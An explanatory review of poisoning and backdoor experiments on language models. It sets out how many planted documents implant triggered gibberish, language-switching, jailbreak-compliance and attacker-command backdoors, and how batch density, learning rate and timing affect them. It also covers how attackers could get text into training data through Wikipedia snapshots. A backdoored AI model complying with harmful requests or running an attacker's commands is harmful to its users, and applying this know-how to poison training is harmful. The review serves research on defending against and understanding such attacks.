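# What pretraining poisoning and backdoor experiments show about when and how small amounts of training data take hold

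## What is a poisoning experiment, and what could it say about alignment data?

Data poisoning means adding material to a model's training data to change how the model behaves. In a poisoning experiment, researchers do this to their own language model. They write a known number of documents, mix them into the training text, and measure whether the model learns the intended behaviour. Most of this work belongs to computer security, where the worry is that an outsider could put such documents on the public web and so get them into a commercial model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used just 250 documents to plant a simple behaviour in models of very different sizes.

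Developers also deliberately add documents, called alignment data, to a model's training so that its later behaviour is safer or closer to stated values. If a few hundred documents can teach a model a bad behaviour, a few hundred well-placed ones might teach it a good one. Whether they would depends on how models train and on what exactly the poisoning experiments measured.

### How a model trains

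A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, it repeatedly predicts the next token. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and even a fairly small model today has several billion of them. For each batch of training text, the computer measures how badly the model predicted it, calculates which way each parameter would have to move to predict that text better, and moves them all a little in that direction. This process is called a gradient step.

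Souly and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models, for part of their work. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained for 143,000 steps, each on a batch of 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 2 million tokens a step and 300 billion in all. A document that occurs once in the data contributes to one of those steps, along with about a thousand other passages.

How far the parameters move at each step depends on the learning rate, which developers vary over the run according to a schedule. *MiniLingua* (2025) describes the schedule used for a small open model for European languages. The rate rose to 0.0025 over the first 6,000 steps and stayed there for 40,000 more. The developers then cut it to 0.0005 because improvement had slowed, and lowered it linearly to zero over the final tenth of the run. During that final tenth, they also changed the data so that high-quality text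 made up 30% of it.

The same document changes the parameters more at the peak of the learning rate schedule than near the end, and an early document is followed by far more text. Moving the insertion point therefore changes both the size of the update and the amount of later training, so researchers have to hold one constant to find out which matters.

The late stretch of training, in which the data improve and the learning rate falls, is now called midtraining. *ReMiT* (2026) describes it by those two shifts, with the learning rate ending near zero. People often put midtraining at about a tenth of base-model training, but the share varies widely. Based on the token counts in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), it was about 29% for SmolLM3 and about 2.5% for Olmo 7B (both figures include training on long documents). So "late in training" can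 mean trillions of tokens or a small fraction of one trillion. The two shifts also tend to happen together. Qwen3's developers raised the share of science, code and reasoning text while speeding up the decay of the learning rate, but *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) notes that this practice doesn't establish whether the pairing is the best one.

Post-training then turns a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example conversations. Preference training, of which DPO is a common form, uses pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for outputs that score well on some test.

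*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all of one such pipeline: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, another 50 or 100 billion of long documents, then SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about 9. Developers ordinarily do their alignment work in post-training, and experiments that place alignment data earlier test whether some of it belongs in the base stages. The two phases are not sharply separated, since the Olmo team deliberately put instruction data into midtraining to prepare the model for post-training.

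### Twenty tokens per parameter

Papers on poisoning keep referring to "Chinchilla-optimal" training. The phrase comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models to find the best way to split a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more text. One of their methods fitted the final loss, a measure of prediction error, with a formula in the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

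L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss due to the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The term in N is the loss from having too small a model, and the term in D is the loss from having too little text. Training compute C is roughly 6ND, so with fixed compute, increasing N means reducing D. Minimising the loss under that limit gives a best ratio D/N that scales as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). The fitted α and β are close to each other, so the exponent is close to zero and the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter as compute grows. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

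If the right amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, so does any fixed percentage of it. Suppose an attacker needs 0.1% of the tokens. For a model with 600 million parameters, that is 12 million tokens, or about 7,000 documents at the average length Souly and colleagues used. For a model with 13 billion parameters, it is about 155,000 documents. The attack therefore gets harder as models grow if it requires a fixed share of the data, but not if it requires a fixed number of documents.

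The Chinchilla-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is also more a convention for experiments than a description of current products. Developers now train small models on far more text than this ratio suggests, because small models are cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter for Llama-3 8B. An experiment at the 20-to-1 ratio therefore mixes the planted documents with about a hundredth of the ordinary text that a model of the same size would see at Llama-3 8B's ratio.

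### Backdoors, and how researchers score them

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, usually a fixed phrase but sometimes a feature of the text such as its style. In one set of experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and they scored it in three ways. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model switches. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it continues in English. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs containing a phrase similar to the trigger on which it continues in English.

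All three measures are needed to show that a model has a backdoor. A model that always wrote in German would have a perfect ASR but a clean accuracy of zero. A model that switched to German at any odd-looking phrase would do well on both scores, and only testing it on near-miss phrases would reveal the problem. Something like this happened when the researchers trained Pythia on a few batches made up wholly of poisoned text. Clean accuracy did not change, but near-trigger accuracy dropped somewhat, then recovered once ordinary training resumed. The model seems to have learned a looser rule at first than the one intended.

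Another common target behaviour is gibberish, usually measured by perplexity, which is roughly the inverse of the probability that a model gives to the average token in a text. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, counted a response as gibberish when its perplexity passed 100, meaning that the average token had less than a 1% chance. Souly and colleagues instead measured how much the trigger raised perplexity and counted a rise of more than 50 as success, so "success" doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two papers.

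### Why use a backdoor as a probe?

Making a model switch into German is of little interest in itself, but it lets researchers measure cleanly how many documents it takes to teach a behaviour. An ordinary training corpus contains an unknown number of documents that bear on, say, honesty, so nobody can state how many it took to make a model honest. With an invented trigger, the corpus starts with no relevant documents, and the researchers know every one they add. The model would not otherwise show the behaviour, so if it appears, the planted documents caused it.

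Ideally, Souly and colleagues would have planted a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, since that is the case people worry about. But a base model continues harmful text anyway, because it has not yet been trained to refuse. They would have had to finish every pretraining run and then put the model through safety training before they could measure the backdoor's effect. They used a switch of language instead because it is out of place at any point in training, so they could watch for it during the run. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, gives the same reason for the choice of gibberish. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and see which ones remain at the end.

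A backdoor is easy to measure because its trigger occurs nowhere else in the corpus, so no clean document teaches the model to do something different when it appears. This also makes backdoors a peculiar guide to alignment data. Good conduct has no trigger and has to show on ordinary inputs, where many other documents already influence what the model does, some of them in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues tested one untriggered behaviour, a planted preference for one product or one false fact over its rival. An unpoisoned model already leans one way or the other on such questions, so they had to score the change against unpoisoned models. Alignment data looks much more like that case than like the switch to German. This is a reason for caution and not yet a finding, since the competition from other documents might matter less than one would expect.

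### Learned, kept, or kept through post-training

A poisoning experiment can test whether the model learned the behaviour, whether the behaviour lasts through further pretraining on clean data (data with no poisoned documents), and whether it lasts through post-training. The answers can differ for the same backdoor, but papers often don't separate these questions. Further clean pretraining adds only web text unrelated to the backdoor, so if the behaviour fades, it does so through forgetting. Post-training changes how the model responds to nearly any prompt, and it may train directly against the planted behaviour.

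The papers also differ in what they mean by "persistence". Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has a measurable effect after SFT and DPO, compared with unpoisoned models. Souly and colleagues measure how much of the language switch remains after at least 1,700 more steps of clean pretraining. They study post-training separately, in a small simulation of safety training, and say they have not assessed how likely backdoors are to survive realistic safety training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) credits both papers with showing that planted behaviours survive SFT and DPO, but only Zhang and colleagues showed this, and for three of their four attacks.

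A behaviour that is missing after post-training may never have been learned. Zhang and colleagues found no measurable sign of their jailbreak backdoor after post-training, and concluded that safety training had overwritten it. But they had no numerical score for the backdoor before post-training, and they acknowledge that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex pattern.

A developer with alignment data has the same three questions but hopes for the opposite answers. It is good if post-training removes a backdoor, but if it removes the effect of alignment data, the effort spent on that data is wasted.

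### From a share of the data to a number of documents

Poisoning attacks are older than large language models. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines, an earlier kind of classifier. Once language models grew large, pretraining one just to poison it cost too much for most researchers, so they turned to the much smaller datasets used in post-training. In nearly all of this work, researchers assumed that the attacker could alter the data.

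Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an attacker could really get malicious text into training data. Their best-known estimate is for Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a snapshot can preserve a malicious edit that volunteers remove shortly afterwards. The researchers used 18 months of edit records to estimate how predictable the snapshots were and how long bad edits stayed up. They concluded that an attacker could get altered text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents, and into between 0.95% and 25.3% of documents in the other languages they examined, depending on the language. They made no edits themselves. They also say that limits on editing and bans on offending addresses would probably keep a real attacker below these rates, so 6.5% is best read as what the timing alone would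 permit. They told Wikipedia's maintainers about the weakness and proposed fixes, such as taking the snapshot in random order.

Zhang and colleagues used that 6.5% to justify giving their imagined attacker 0.1% of all training tokens, or a billion in every trillion. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, an open model, and 6.5% of that is about 0.27% of the whole. (They apply the 6.5% to tokens, but Carlini and colleagues estimated it for documents.) The calculation is now out of date. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put Wikipedia at only 0.067% of the documents in a more recent corpus. They add that planted text has to get through crawling and filtering before any model trains on it. For text that outsiders post on other people's web pages, they estimate the chance of inclusion at about 0.13%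 per page, which over a whole web crawl would still reach more documents than Wikipedia contributes.

None of this is a problem for a developer with alignment data, who controls the training mixture and can put any number of documents anywhere in it. If anything from the poisoning experiments applies to alignment data, it is their findings about how models learn, but measuring poison as a percentage of the training data made those findings harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues trained every model, from 604 million parameters to 7 billion, on the same 100 billion tokens. A poisoning rate of 0.1% therefore always meant 100 million poisoned tokens, and lowering the rate also lowered the count. Their results could not show whether the model responds to the share of poisoned text or to the amount. Souly and colleagues tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing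 the amount of clean data.

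## How many documents does it take to implant a behaviour?

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents implanted a gibberish-producing backdoor in every model, while 100 did so in none. The number of documents needed did not visibly change with model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

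The researchers trained models of four sizes (600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters) at the Chinchilla-optimal ratio of training text to parameters. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, which made eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they trained separate models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random throughout training. They repeated each of these 24 setups with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. To test a model, they gave it 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next.

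The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. The 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens, the standard 20 per parameter, so the poisoned share was 0.0035%. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion, so its poisoned share was 0.00016%. If the attack's success depended on that share, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to have the same effect on the larger model as 250 had on the smaller one.

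With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, where a rise of 50 counts as success. Anthropic's plots of these runs also show roughly how many documents were needed. With 500 documents, all four sizes began to produce gibberish between about a quarter and just over half of the way through training, after seeing roughly 125 to 275 of the documents. With 250, the timing differed somewhat by model size. The 2-billion-parameter model began to respond after about 45% of training (roughly 110 documents), the 7- and 13-billion models after 55% to 60% (roughly 140 to 150), and the 600-million model only after about 75% (roughly 190).

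The models picked up the behaviour after between 100 and 200 documents, and the runs with 100 may have ended just too early. The smallest model also learned it most weakly, with a final rise of about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others. "Near-constant" is a fair description of the number of documents needed, though 250 is not a precise figure.

Comparing the smallest model with the largest changes both model size and the amount of training text. A bigger model might be better at learning from a few examples, by enough to hide the diluting effect of the extra text. The runs with half and double the usual text avoid this problem by keeping model size fixed. At 600 million parameters, the gibberish behaviour took hold after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the model was trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. At 2 billion parameters, it took hold after about 100 to 200,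 whether the model was trained on 20, 40 or 80 billion. Quadrupling the clean text therefore had no visible effect on the attack in the plots. However, fourfold is not a wide range, and these runs covered only the two smaller model sizes.

These runs also can't show whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned documents, the number of poisoned tokens or the number of gradient steps that include some poison. The three rise together because the poisoned documents all had similar lengths and because scattering them at random puts most of them in batches with no other poisoned document.

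### Switching from English to German

Switching languages is a more specific behaviour than producing gibberish, because the model has to keep writing sensible text, but in German. Souly and colleagues tested the language switch on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. To save money, they resumed from a public checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) halfway through its original training run instead of training from scratch. They continued for 300 steps, with poisoned passages making up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, or about 300 to 15,000 passages at Pythia's batch size.

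A run with a lower poisoning rate takes longer to reach a given number of poisoned passages, so by then it has trained on more clean text. When the researchers plotted attack success against the number of poisoned passages seen, the curves for different rates overlapped. Across a fiftyfold range of rates, the number of passages again predicted success, and the rate added little to the prediction. However, the stretch of training was short, and the model had already finished half of its pretraining before it was trained on any poison.

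The figure of 250 is specific to one behaviour and one set of conditions. In a related test, researchers gave Pythia batches made up entirely of poisoned passages, and it took about four batches, or roughly 4,000 passages, to plant the switch to German reliably. That is sixteen times as many as it took to teach gibberish, but at least part of the difference is due to packing the poison so densely, which is wasteful.

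### The same test in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues used fine-tuning to test a jailbreak backdoor directly, since a chat model already refuses harmful requests. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to comply with such requests when the trigger was present. Their datasets had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. For each size, they varied the number of poisoned examples, which they mixed in at random.

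Over this hundredfold range, the amount of clean data had little effect on attack success. The model also kept refusing when the trigger was missing or slightly wrong. In one run with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, it complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and with none that lacked it.

For every poisoned example, the researchers added a harmful question without the trigger, followed by a refusal, so the number of these refusals rose with the number of poisoned examples and not with the size of the dataset. The data that grew a hundredfold was ordinary, harmless instruction data, which has little bearing on whether to refuse. The experiment therefore shows only that unrelated data doesn't dilute a backdoor much. Adding 100,000 refusals would have been a harder test.

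The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. It needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn the harmful behaviour, and they could not say why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains models. They also taught it to switch to German. Success passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

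### What a fitted curve shows

Souly and colleagues also looked for formulas to describe these results. They used symbolic regression, in which a program tries out many combinations of simple operations and keeps those that fit the data well. For the Llama experiments it arrived at

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

where n is the total number of training examples and b is the number of poisoned ones. The term 0.86^b shrinks by 14% with every poisoned example. Once it is close to zero, n is raised to a power close to zero, and the result is close to 1 however large n is. So dataset size matters when there are few poisoned examples and stops mattering when there are many:

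| Poisoned examples (b) | ASR with n = 1,000 | ASR with n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

In the row for 20, the exponent is 0.86^20, or about 0.049. Raising 1,000 to the power −0.049 gives 0.71, and multiplying by 0.86 gives 0.61. The same steps with 100,000 give 0.57 and then 0.49, so a hundred times as much data lowers the success rate by about a fifth.

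The formula also gives the number of poisoned examples needed to reach a given success rate. A 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The required number grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. If the attacker had to poison a fixed share of the data, the number would rise from 17 to 1,700.

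The researchers warn against relying on these formulas. Many functions look alike within the range they tested, and adding or removing a few data points can lead the program to a different equation. The result also depends on which mathematical operations the program may use. There are signs of this in the formulas themselves. The Llama curve can never rise above 0.86, yet the model with 100 poisoned examples complied 96% of the time. The curve for GPT-3.5-turbo's switch to German, (2/n)^(0.9^b), reaches 80% at about 32 to 37 poisoned examples, when the experiments needed at least 50. (The rounding of 0.9 to a single digit might account for that.)

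The rule for choosing a formula also selected the simplest one that used the success rate, the poison count and the dataset size n together, so the rule may partly explain the weak dependence on n. However, the formula for Pythia's pretraining does not include n. The curves are a convenient summary of what happened between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, but they are no basis for predicting what happens at a trillion tokens.

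### Why doesn't clean text dilute the effect?

A few hundred documents can implant a behaviour in a model even when the rest of its training data contains billions of tokens. There are several proposed explanations, some better supported by evidence than others.

The oldest idea is that larger models learn more from each example. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues used around 100 poisoned examples to teach models to misread negative texts as positive whenever a chosen phrase appeared. A model with 3 billion parameters made the intended mistake more than twice as often as one with 770 million, and the larger models needed fewer training steps to learn it. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues also concluded that larger models are more susceptible, in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), but they note that the earlier results were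 mixed. When Wan and colleagues tried to make models produce random text instead, the 770-million and 3-billion models were about equally susceptible, and the 11-billion model was less susceptible than either.

If this explanation is right, two effects could be cancelling out in the from-scratch runs. Larger models are trained on more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but they also learn more from each poisoned document. Souly and colleagues suggest something like this, and their data allow one rough check. The 600-million-parameter model on double data and the 2-billion-parameter model on half data were trained on nearly the same amount of text (24 and 20 billion tokens), and the larger one responded after somewhat fewer poisoned documents. But the ranges overlap, and the number shows no sign of dropping further between 2 billion and 13 billion parameters.

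*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tests the effect of model size more cleanly. Its main experiments varied only model size, training models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poison. The backdoor made a command-line assistant run a command of the attacker's choosing. With the more effective of two triggers, the smallest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of prompts, the middle model on 52% and the largest on 93%. The researchers measured these rates after post-training, though, and they suspect that larger models are better at retaining the association through that stage. The increase may therefore reflect how well the models kept the behaviour more than how well they learned it.

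A different explanation is that no clean text contradicts the lesson, because an invented trigger occurs only in the poisoned documents. Suppose a phrase occurs in p poisoned documents, where gibberish follows it, and in k clean documents, where ordinary text follows it. A model that matched its training data perfectly would produce gibberish after that phrase with probability

p / (p + k)

If the phrase is invented, k is zero and the probability is 1, however much other text there is. Suppose instead that the phrase is fairly common and occurs in 1,000 clean documents in the 600-million-parameter model's corpus. With 250 poisoned documents, the probability is 250/1,250, or 20%. The 13-billion-parameter model's corpus is about 22 times larger and would contain the phrase in about 21,700 clean documents, so the probability falls to about 1%. For a common phrase, the number of poisoned documents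 an attacker needs therefore grows in proportion to the corpus.

This argument applies to an ideal learner, and real models don't match their data perfectly. It describes what training moves towards, but not how many documents it takes to get there. Souly and colleagues did not vary how common the trigger was, so this explanation of their result is plausible but still conjecture.

Experiments where the poison and the clean text do compete provide some indirect support. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much poisoning worsens a model's predictions of ordinary text, which every clean document affects. They found that the relative rise in perplexity, Δ, grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share of the data, ε, so that Δ ≈ Cε^a.

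The simplest theory predicts that the exponent a equals 2. A small amount of poison shifts the model's parameters in proportion to ε, and because the clean model is at a minimum of the loss, a small shift raises the loss only in proportion to the shift's square. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which the paper attributes to clean data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. The damage changes smoothly with the poisoning rate, so there is no point at which a few hundred documents suddenly become enough.

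Graf and colleagues saw a similar gradual response when they tried to shift a model's preference between two products or facts, with no trigger involved. In their smallest base model, which has 65 million parameters, the preference shifted by 3 percentage points at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, about 10 points at 0.01% and about 19 at 0.1%. Neither experiment held the number of poisoned documents fixed while adding clean data, so they don't prove that the effect depends on the rate rather than the number. In both, though, the effect kept growing with the amount of poison over a wide range, whereas triggered backdoors go from no success to near-complete success within a few hundred documents.

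Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned one user's name. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these poisoned lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt included the name, and in English if it didn't. Without the clean lists, longer training had no effect, and twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4% of answers.

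The researchers' explanation is that the task and the name always occur together in the poisoned lists, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German, and training more easily attaches the behaviour to the task. The clean lists have the same task without the name or the German, so only the name could account for the difference. When the researchers used general instruction data for the clean examples instead, the effect vanished, so the clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones.

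They put this into a simple regression model. With p poisoned examples, m clean ones and a similarity q between 0 and 1, the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qm))

where a and c are constants that describe how readily the model changes its response to the task and to the trigger. For illustration they use a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. With unlimited clean data, the last term disappears and L approaches 1/(1 + c/p), which is 0.77 here and depends only on p. With 500 poisoned examples, the same limit is 0.25. In this model, then, the number of poisoned examples sets a ceiling, and clean data only brings the backdoor closer to it.

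The experiments fit this only in part. With 100,000 clean examples, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 led to German in 18% of answers and 1,500 in 70%. But with 500 poisoned examples, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor. Its rate peaked at 10% and 24% in two runs with 25,000 clean examples, and at 0% and 2% in two runs with 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned examples there was no such decline, even with 400,000 clean ones. So just above the minimum number of poisoned examples, dilution seems to weaken the backdoor, as one would naively expect, and the fitted curve for Llama shows the same pattern.

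Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and unusually, none of their poisoned examples visibly shows the behaviour. Something similar may happen with web documents, but that is a guess. It is somewhat plausible because a pretraining corpus contains plenty of ordinary prose without the trigger. It would also fit the recovery of Pythia's near-trigger accuracy once ordinary training resumed.

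### How the documents reach the model

The number of documents needed also depends on how concentrated they are within batches. In another set of Pythia runs, Souly and colleagues poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of a batch, and used such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. When the percentage was higher, the model needed more poisoned passages in total and only slightly fewer training steps. For a given percentage, it needed the same number of poisoned passages whether or not clean batches came in between.

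The researchers suggest that a model has to take a certain number of separate gradient steps on poisoned data. This is plausible because fifty similar passages in one batch push the parameters in much the same direction at once. If the same passages arrive one at a time, the model changes after each one, so the next update can correct some of the remaining error. The researchers measured the effect of density, but they present this explanation as a hypothesis and leave it for further work. The number of steps can't be the full explanation, since four steps were enough when every passage in the batch was poisoned.

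How documents are distributed across batches matters little to an outsider whose documents are scattered across a huge corpus, because two of them will seldom share a batch. It matters more to a developer with alignment data, who decides how to mix it in. If the finding carries over to alignment data, concentrating a small set of documents in a few batches has less effect than spreading it over many.

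There may also be a limit to how thinly poison can be spread across batches. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples with batches of different sizes. With 16, 32 or 64 examples to a batch, the model never learned to answer in German, although training took more steps than with larger batches. With 256, each batch held slightly more than one poisoned example on average, and the model learned the behaviour weakly in two runs out of three and hardly at all in the other. This can't be a general rule, because Souly and colleagues planted their German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo with a batch size of one, and nearly all batches in their from-scratch runs held no poison. Perhaps poisoned examples need to share a batch only when their signal is faint, but no experiment has settled this.

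The learning rate has the clearest effect on how many poisoned examples a model needs, with lower rates requiring more. With GPT-3.5-turbo and 1,000 training examples, Souly and colleagues needed 20 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at the highest rate they tried, and 90 at a rate sixteen times lower. Llama behaved in the same way. By contrast, a hundredfold change in the amount of clean data barely changed the number needed. The choice of optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes, can also matter. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the usual optimiser with plain gradient descent, their German backdoor disappeared.

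Both results come from fine-tuning. In the from-scratch runs, the poisoned documents appeared at random points across the whole learning-rate schedule, which averages out any such effect. The number of documents needed is therefore nearly constant only for a given way of training, and changing the schedule or the batches could change it.

### Do harder behaviours take more documents?

Souly and colleagues left open whether the number of documents needed grows with the complexity of the behaviour, and whether the pattern continues in larger models. The more recent pretraining experiments don't answer the second question because their models are smaller. Graf and colleagues went up to 1.3 billion parameters and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* went up to 4 billion, while Souly and colleagues went up to 13 billion. None of these experiments used close to the trillions of tokens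 that current commercial models are trained on.

Some evidence suggests that complex behaviours take many more documents to implant. Besides its main experiments, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports a series of runs with small numbers of poisoned documents, most of them using roughly the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text for each model size. The behaviour is the one described above, in which an assistant runs an attacker's command. The table gives the results for the weaker of the two triggers, after all stages of post-training. A prompt counts as a success if the assistant produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

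| Model size | Training text | Poisoned documents | Prompts with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 250 | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 2,500 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 250 | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 2,500 | 1.4% |
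| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | about 500,000 | 20.0% |

With the other trigger, 250 documents also had no effect at any of the three sizes, and 2,500 had none at the two smaller sizes where the researchers tried them. The scoring is also generous, since the 1.4% for the 4-billion-parameter model with 2,500 documents corresponds to 0.07% of individual attempts.

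These figures are not directly comparable with the 250 documents that sufficed for gibberish. The poisoned documents here were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each going by the stated poisoning rates, so 250 of them total about 50,000 tokens instead of 420,000. By token count, the fair comparison is with the runs that used 2,500 documents, and those barely worked. These models were also tested after post-training, whereas Souly and colleagues tested their gibberish backdoor straight after pretraining. A result of zero could therefore mean either that pretraining never implanted the backdoor or that post-training removed it. Testing the base model can't show which, because it has not yet learned the chat format in which the command would appear.

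Even allowing for both differences, the gibberish backdoor needed far less data. It was fully effective at 420,000 tokens, while this one worked on only a fifth of prompts at about 100 million.

It is harder to tell whether the number of documents needed for this behaviour stays constant as clean data grows. At 50,000 documents, success was 20.8% in the model that read 40 billion tokens and 0.8% in the larger model that read 100 billion. This looks like dilution, but each figure comes from a single run, and results in this experiment vary a great deal between runs. In the main experiments, three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with identical settings and about 500,000 documents ranged from 3.8% to 20%. The 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged only 4% over three runs, with ten times as many documents as the single run that reached 20.8%. Testing whether the near-constant number holds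 for anything more complicated than producing gibberish or German would take several runs at each document count, with the amount of clean text varied on its own.

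## Does it matter when in training the documents appear?

A document's timing could matter because a model might learn a behaviour more easily at some points in training than at others, or because it might lose part of the behaviour before training ends. Souly and colleagues found that the insertion point made little difference to how easily a model learned to switch to German. How much of the behaviour remains at the end is less clear, and depends on how much clean training follows and on the learning rate at the time. There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers planted a backdoor early in a full pretraining run, stopped adding poison, and tested the finished model.

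### Learning at different points in pretraining

Souly and colleagues compared insertion points using three saved copies of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000-step run. These copies had already been trained on about 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens of ordinary text. The researchers trained each copy on ten batches containing only poisoned passages and tested it along the way. All three reached a high ASR after about four batches, so training on four times as much clean text beforehand did not make the model noticeably harder to poison.

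Pythia's learning rate falls during training, so the later copies would normally get smaller updates. To remove this difference, the researchers trained all three copies at the low rate Pythia had reached by step 142,000. When they repeated the test with each copy's original rate, reaching a high ASR again took roughly four batches, but the results from step 35,000, where the rate was highest, were more erratic.

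This is a little surprising, since the same researchers found that fine-tuning at lower learning rates required several times as many poisoned examples. The test may be too coarse to detect such a difference. Each batch adds 1,024 poisoned passages, so a model that needed 3,200 and one that needed 4,000 would both appear to need four batches. Four batches also contain far more passages than the 250 documents used in the from-scratch runs, so it is still unclear whether a few hundred scattered documents would work equally well at all three points.

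The test also leaves out the start of training. Step 35,000 is 24% of the way through the run, when a model already writes fluent English. In the first few thousand steps, it is still learning common words and grammar, and it is unlikely to learn to switch to German before it can write German. The from-scratch runs included poisoned documents from the beginning, but they all included later ones too, so they can't show what the earliest documents contributed.

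### How fast a backdoor fades

Souly and colleagues also looked at what happens once the poison stops. They took the copy from step 142,000, trained it on five poisoned batches, and then completed the last 995 steps of Pythia's original run on clean data. The ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps t:

ASR(t) ≈ a − b log t

where a and b are constants. On a curve like this, the ASR falls as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. If the curve continued, the ASR would fall by the same amount again by step 10,000, and once more by step 100,000. A backdoor planted a third of the way through the run would then suffer only two more such drops before the end.

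We have little reason to trust that extrapolation. The clean stretch covered only the last 0.7% of the run, when Pythia's learning rate was at its lowest and each clean batch changed the model least. *FOREVER* (2026), a paper about how models forget old tasks as they learn new ones, cites evidence that forgetting in language models is fast at first and slower later, which fits the Pythia curve. But it argues that training steps are a poor measure of time, because a model changes much more in some steps than in others, and it measures time by the size of the parameter updates instead. By that measure, very little time passes in the last thousand steps of a pretraining run.

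The researchers ran a longer test from the halfway point, step 71,000. They planted the German backdoor in three ways, varying how much of each poisoned batch was poison and how often such batches appeared. Once the attack success rate was close to 100%, they switched to clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly in all three cases, but at different speeds. One version weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

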